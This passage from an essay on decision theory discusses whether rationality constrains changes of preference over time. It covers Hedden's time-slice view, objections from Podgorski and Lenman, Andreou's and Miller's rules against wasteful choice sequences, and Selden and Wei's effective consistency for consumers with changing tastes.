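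Somebody who keeps separability has to fault one of the man's preferences instead, and it isn't easy to say which. Gustafsson's remark about lumps of sugar offers some help. If 16 feels different from 0 and 15 doesn't, the man can tell 15 from 16 indirectly, so at least some of the steps make a difference he can notice. But the difference would be very slight, and refusing $10,000 to avoid it would seem less reasonable than taking the money.

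## A banana for an apple and back

Mr. S paid $60 to get back the contract he started with because his preferences formed a cycle. People without cyclic preferences can also pay to end up where they started. Doody begins his paper with someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and another nickel to trade back. Suppose Maria makes the same trades for ten cents each. At noon she prefers the apple by more than ten cents, and at one o'clock she prefers the banana by more than ten cents. She ends up with her banana and twenty cents less.

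Whether this was foolish depends on what the apple was worth to her between the trades. Perhaps she spent the hour drawing it, which she enjoyed as much as being given 50 cents, and then wanted the banana for lunch. Then her preferences concern different times, like Theo's about his shirts, and she is 30 cents better off than if she had kept the banana. If an hour with the apple is worth $a$ cents to her and an hour with the banana is worth $b$, the two trades benefit her exactly when $a-b>20$.

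Suppose that the apple stayed in her bag and that she cares only about her money and which fruit she eats at two o'clock. At noon she had every reason to think she would still want the apple at two. By one o'clock her taste had changed, though she had learned nothing about either fruit. At both times she preferred a banana and 20 cents to just a banana, so the two trades left her worse off by both of her rankings. But each trade got her the fruit she preferred when she paid for it. If rationality concerns only single moments, it is hard to find one at which she was irrational.

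### Hedden's two claims

Hedden accepts this consequence. His time-slice rationality combines Synchronicity, the claim that every requirement of rationality concerns a person's attitudes at a single time, with Impartiality, the principle that a person's own past attitudes should be treated like other people's. At one o'clock, Maria's memory of wanting an apple therefore counts the same as knowing that her sister wanted one. It may be evidence that the apples are good, but it doesn't commit her to eating one.

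Hedden accepts internalism, the modest idea that what is rational for a person depends on her own perspective. He argues that her perspective at a given time consists of her mental states at that time, so those states determine what is rational for her then. Doody explains the appeal of this view by comparing a rule about what a person wanted last week to the advice "Buy the winning lottery ticket." That advice is excellent but doesn't help someone who can't tell which ticket will win, and the rule doesn't help someone who has forgotten what she wanted.

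The other argument uses a puzzle about personal identity, recounted in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016). A machine vaporises a woman called Pre and creates two duplicates of her, Lefty and Righty, in different cities. It isn't clear whether Pre survives as one of them, both or neither. Hedden thinks we can still say what Lefty ought to believe, because we need to know only what evidence she has. If a rule required people to fit their present beliefs to their past ones, we would first have to decide whether Lefty is Pre. Something similar seems true of preferences. If Pre bought an apple before she entered the machine and Lefty would rather have a banana, we can advise Lefty about lunch without deciding whether she is Pre.

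Hedden knows that people whose preferences change can defeat their own purposes. In his variation on Parfit's Russian, as Lenman describes it, a nobleman gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age. The gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept his money. Hedden answers that rationality governs individual actions, not sequences of them. He thinks stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful but not required by rationality.

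Hedden still thinks that for any body of evidence there is just one rational set of ultimate preferences, which are preferences between complete possible worlds. If the nobleman's ultimate preferences changed between his two gifts, though he had learned nothing relevant, then he was irrational at one of the two times. His fault was having the wrong preferences at that time, and he would have been at fault even if he had held them all along. Maria is harder to criticise in this way, because she may always have wanted to eat whichever fruit she would enjoy more, and only discovered at one o'clock which it was.

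Most people who dislike diachronic requirements will be reluctant to avoid them this way, because if rationality fixes everybody's ultimate preferences, it leaves much less room for differences of taste than Hume did. Lenman adds that nobody really has preferences of this kind, which is similar to nostalgebraist's point about whole histories.

### The student who keeps changing her major

Hedden discusses a student who wants a degree but keeps changing her mind about which subject to study. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls her Capricious Carrie. She wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, for no particular reason. If she goes on like this, she will never meet the requirements for any degree.

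Hedden wants to say that Carrie is irrational without appealing to a diachronic requirement. The reviewer tentatively takes him to mean that her unsettled desires about what to study don't fit with her present desire for a degree. The reviewer objects that her desires are settled on any given day. If on Tuesday she wants to study philosophy, that fits with wanting a degree. The reviewer suggests that Hedden should accept this and say that Carrie lacks decisiveness, which is a flaw of character rather than of rationality.

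I think Hedden can say more than this. After a year of weekly changes, Carrie has strong evidence that she won't stay with philosophy. If she enrols in it on Tuesday and confidently expects to graduate in it, she is ignoring evidence that she has on Tuesday. If she accepts the evidence, she should look for a way to get a degree anyway, perhaps through a general course that combines subjects. Both criticisms concern her attitudes at a single time. But neither applies to her first few changes, before she has a record to learn from, or to Maria, who has traded fruit once.

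### Objections from Podgorski and Lenman

Podgorski compares Hedden's argument from internalism to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At each instant, a flying arrow occupies only its own space. Zeno concluded that it never moves, but motion happens over a period rather than at an instant. Podgorski grants that a person's mental states at one time determine which attitudes are rational for her then, but it doesn't follow that rationality can be assessed only at single times. A person can easily disobey the order "Don't move!" over a minute, though not at any single instant. An internalist need only say that whether someone is rational during an hour depends on her mental life during that hour.

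Podgorski thinks that diachronic requirements apply to processes such as reasoning. In one of his examples, Minnie enjoys breaking promises but is too superstitious to break one made on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth, she promises to come to Podgorski's party. He knows all this and starts to form the belief that she will come, which takes a moment. Just as he finishes forming it, he forgets the date. The evidence he has at that instant suggests that she won't come. But to have formed the belief that she won't, he would have had to disregard good evidence while he was thinking. Podgorski concludes that the rational belief to form was the one his earlier evidence supported.

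This approach also suggests an answer to the puzzle about Lefty. The answer depends on whether Lefty's thoughts developed out of Pre's in the right way, not on whether they are the same person. An example of two people struck by lightning shows why the causal connection is important. One starts to reason from some evidence, but the lightning stops her halfway. The other has done no reasoning, but the lightning happens to leave her brain in the state it would be in halfway through the same reasoning, and she goes on to the conclusion. The first half of one history and the second half of the other would together look like sound reasoning at every moment, but neither person formed a belief in response to the evidence.

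Hedden replied that he didn't find these cases convincing, though he conceded that there might be requirements on processes like reasoning. He argued that any such requirements would derive from synchronic ones, because a way of reasoning is rational only insofar as it tends to produce attitudes that are rational at each time.

The dispute about reasoning makes little difference to Maria's case. If her taste for apples simply faded, she made no mistake in reasoning. Rationality could impose diachronic requirements of Podgorski's kind without requiring people to keep the same preferences.

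Lenman makes a different complaint, that Hedden cares only whether people arrive at the right attitudes, not how. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random. By coincidence, each is exactly what rationality requires. It would be strange to call her rational. Hedden's reply to Podgorski partly answers this, since choosing at random doesn't tend to produce rational attitudes. But if having the right attitudes is all that ultimately matters, it isn't obvious why Professor Lucky should need a reliable method of getting them.

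Lenman also finds a tension in Hedden's argument against Hume. Hedden relies on Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday but minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Lenman points out that the man's attitude to the same pain changes between Monday and Tuesday, and that Hedden has already said such changes aren't irrational. Hedden could answer that the man is irrational on Monday, when he chooses agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. But that choice seems absurd largely because he will care about the agony when it comes. Lenman, following Sharon Street, says that if the man didn't care about it even on Tuesday, he would be so strange that we would have no good grounds for calling him irrational.

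### A flattering story

Doody takes no side on whether Hedden is right, but asks why Maria seems irrational if he is. The contestant who put a $50 voucher in the wrong box because she didn't know where the ranch holiday was was just unlucky. Doody compares her with a contestant on another show who knows that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. This second contestant slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in box B. Moments later she thinks of the slopes, decides she would rather ski, and takes box A, losing the voucher.

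Putting the voucher in B was reasonable. If $p$ is the chance that she will choose A, a voucher in B is worth $50(1-p)$ to her and a voucher in A is worth $50p$, so putting it in B is at least as good whenever $p\le½$. Taking A was also reasonable, assuming that by then she preferred skiing by more than $50. Yet most of us judge her more harshly than the contestant who wanted the ranch.

Doody's explanation is that she could have hidden her loss. If she had taken B, everyone would have thought she had wanted the beach all along and had planned well. The other contestant couldn't have hidden anything, because the audience knew the odds and could see which holiday was in which box. People depend on cooperation and look for partners who are predictable and don't lose bets. Doody suggests that social evolution has therefore given us a desire to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories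 about ourselves. We have this desire even when nobody is watching, much as we like calorie-free sweeteners even though our taste for sweetness evolved to lead us to calories.

This makes it possible to criticise Maria for what she does at one o'clock. Suppose she then prefers the banana by 30 cents, so trading back gains her 20 cents after the fee. If she keeps the apple, she can pass for someone who simply wanted an apple. If passing for such a person is worth 25 cents to her, trading back is a mistake by her own standards at that moment. If it is worth only 5 cents, she should trade, and she has done nothing irrational.

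A simpler explanation might be that the skier was wrong about herself, while the other contestant was wrong about a box. Doody replies that for a time-slice theorist, a person's later preferences are as external to her as the contents of a box. This is a fair reply, since Doody is asking what follows if time-slice rationality is true, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that theory.

An alien that didn't care what anyone thought of it would be a harder case, because it would still seem silly if it paid 20 cents to get its own banana back. Doody replies that we shouldn't trust this impression, because we call people irrational partly to pressure them to be predictable, and we do this out of habit even to an alien. That may be so, but the alien does care about its 20 cents and has lost them for nothing, which seems a more direct reason for thinking it silly.

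### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

Unlike Maria's tastes, Abraham's don't change. In Broome's story, he would rather have stayed at home than turn back at the foot of the mountain, because setting out has damaged Isaac's trust. But he doesn't prefer obeying God to either of these outcomes, or either of them to obeying. His preferences are incomplete, like those of someone who can't decide between an apple and an orange, even when the orange comes with a penny.

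At the foot of the mountain, he can no longer stay at home, so he may obey or turn back. Whether he was right to set out depends on what he expected to do when he got there. He did nothing wrong if he was certain that he would obey, but if he was certain that he would turn back, he chose something he thought worse than staying.

To see what happens in between, suppose that staying is worth 10 to him and turning back 8, while any value from 0 to 20 is a reasonable one to put on obeying. Suppose also that he may choose whatever comes out best on at least one of these values. Let $q$ be the chance that he will turn back. If obeying is worth 20, then setting out is worth

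$$8q+20(1-q)=20-12q,$$

which is at least 10 as long as $q$ is no more than 5/6. Abraham could think it quite likely that he would turn back, set out anyway, and turn back, without making a choice that a purely synchronic view could criticise.

Hedden could avoid this result if the one rational set of ultimate preferences ranked every pair of outcomes. Abraham would then be irrational for not ranking the outcomes, whatever he went on to do. If the rational set leaves some pairs unranked, Hedden has to say that Abraham was merely unfortunate or indecisive. Turning back would, by contrast, violate Bratman's norm of stability.

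Our intuitions here support diachronic requirements less than one might expect. Doody discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student must choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his sick mother. In Doody's version, he joins the army, completes his training, and then goes home. He would have done better to stay with his mother from the start, but few people would call him irrational. Doody suggests several reasons for this. So much is at stake that it would be selfish to stay in the army just to seem consistent. Months have passed since he joined. And a choice like this can change the kind of person he is, in which case he may no longer care about the story of who he was.

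Sarah Moss, whom Doody quotes, observes that we are most inclined to criticise people who change their minds quickly, repeatedly or without reflection. Abraham would seem irrational if he had turned round every ten minutes on the way to the mountain, but if he had turned back once, after thinking about his son for three days, it would seem odd to insist that he should have gone on.

### Andreou on a series of choices

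Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* (2023) that there are requirements on how people pursue their ends over time. In her view, people prefer some outcomes to others and also put outcomes into categories such as "poor", "good" and "great". Unless something unexpected happens, a series of choices shouldn't leave a person with an outcome in a lower category than another that was available. Thoma discusses Andreou's view in *Preferences* (2024).

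This requirement applies most clearly to the self-torturer. He thinks some settings on his dial are good and others terrible, even if he can't say exactly where the good ones end, so he must not finish at a terrible one. Andreou allows him to have cyclic preferences, but rationality may require him to choose against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised May 2025) cites her account as a recent attempt to explain what makes some outcomes of a cycle unacceptable.

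The categories are less help with small losses, since a banana is presumably in the same category as a banana and 20 cents. For these cases Andreou has another principle, that it is irrational to make choices that lead to an outcome just like an available alternative except worse in one respect. Maria's outcome differs from keeping her original banana only in the loss of 20 cents, and Abraham's return differs from staying at home only in the damage to Isaac's trust. So both seem to have chosen irrationally by this principle.

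However, the contestant who lost her voucher through bad luck also seems to violate the principle, because she could have had the same ranch holiday with the voucher. To excuse her, we have to make an exception for unexpected developments, as Andreou does for her requirement about categories. But Maria didn't expect to go off apples, so the exception may apply to her too. Abraham has no such excuse if he knew all along that he might turn back. On this view, he may be easier to criticise than Maria, even though his preferences stayed the same.

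Thoma thinks we may not need the categories if we accept diachronic requirements. In 1980, Nicholas Miller proposed a rule that uses only preferences. Option A covers option B if a person prefers A to B and to everything she ranks below B. The rule forbids choosing a covered option. It gives these results for Mr. S.

| Outcome | He prefers it to | He prefers to it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | B, and A less $60 | C | no |
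| Contract B | C | A, and A less $60 | no |
| Contract C | A, and A less $60 | B | no |
| Contract A less $60 | B | A and C | yes, by A |

If Mr. S applies the rule to the whole series of offers, he may finish with any of the three contracts, but not with his original one and $60 less. The rule also forbids Abraham to turn back after setting out, because staying at home covers that outcome. And it forbids Maria to finish with a banana and 20 cents less, whether we use her ranking at noon or at one. But like Andreou's principle, the rule needs an exception for surprises. It also requires people to consider options they have already lost, a requirement that Hedden, and anyone who accepts separability, will reject.

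Thoma doesn't think that preferences are the ultimate standard either, because they can misrepresent what a person cares about, as in cases of temptation. Somebody might even prefer an option that she considers worse in one respect and better in none, and it would be perverse to say that rationality requires her to choose it. Thoma thinks that Andreou's categories can be mistaken in the same way, so a person must ultimately serve her attitudes to particular features of her options, such as pain or money.

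### Changing tastes in a market

Even if rationality doesn't forbid changes of taste, we can ask how much harm they do. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) consider a consumer who spreads her wealth over three periods and whose preferences change after the first. Ordinarily, she spends differently depending on whether she ignores the change (naive choice) or plans for it (sophisticated choice). Sometimes, though, both lead to the same spending at all prices and levels of wealth, and a person with unchanging preferences would spend the same way. Selden and Wei call such a consumer effectively consistent.

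Suppose Maria has $120 to spend over three periods, with constant prices and no interest, and her utility from spending $c$ in a period is $\ln c$. In the first period, she gives the three periods weights of 1, ½ and ½. In the second, she gives the remaining two periods weights of 1 and ½. With logarithmic utility, she divides her money in proportion to the weights, so she first plans to spend $60, $30 and $30. In the second period, she divides the remaining $60 into $40 and $20. If she had foreseen this, she would still have spent $60 in the first period, because the share she spends then doesn't depend on how she will divide the rest. Either way, she spends $60, $40 and $20, as she would have if her weights had always been 1, ⅔ and ⅓.

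Selden and Wei give two conditions, each of which is enough for effective consistency. One covers cases like Maria's, in which spending in the first period doesn't depend on later prices. More precisely, her preferences in both periods must have the form

$$U^{(i)}(c_1,c_2,c_3)=f^{(i)}\big(g(c_1)c_2,\ g(c_1)c_3\big),$$

where $i$ is 1 or 2 and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are what she consumes in each period. The function $f$ may change between periods but $g$ may not. The other condition requires that each extra unit consumed in the last period always adds the same amount of utility, and that the utilities of the separate periods simply add up. Selden and Wei leave open whether there are other ways to be effectively consistent.

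They prove that if every consumer satisfies one of these conditions and correctly expects future prices, there is a market equilibrium in which sophisticated consumers use all their wealth, so nobody ends up with goods worth less than what she started with. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv had proved a similar result in 2007 for consumers whose utility is a sum of separate utilities for each period. They also showed that without such a restriction, a consumer whose tastes change can waste part of her wealth even in a competitive market.

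This protection depends on the market. Selden and Wei acknowledge that an effectively consistent consumer could still lose money to someone offering her a series of carefully chosen trades. In their market, everyone faces the same prices and there are no fees, so if an apple and a banana cost the same, Maria could exchange one for the other and back without losing money. She paid 20 cents for her banana because someone charged her for each exchange.

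Effective consistency also does not mean that she gets what she originally wanted. By her first-period preferences, spending $60, $40 and $20 is only as good as having about $116.50 and dividing it as she had planned. At the start, she would therefore have been willing to give up about $3.50 to make sure that she kept to her plan, even though she loses no wealth in the market.
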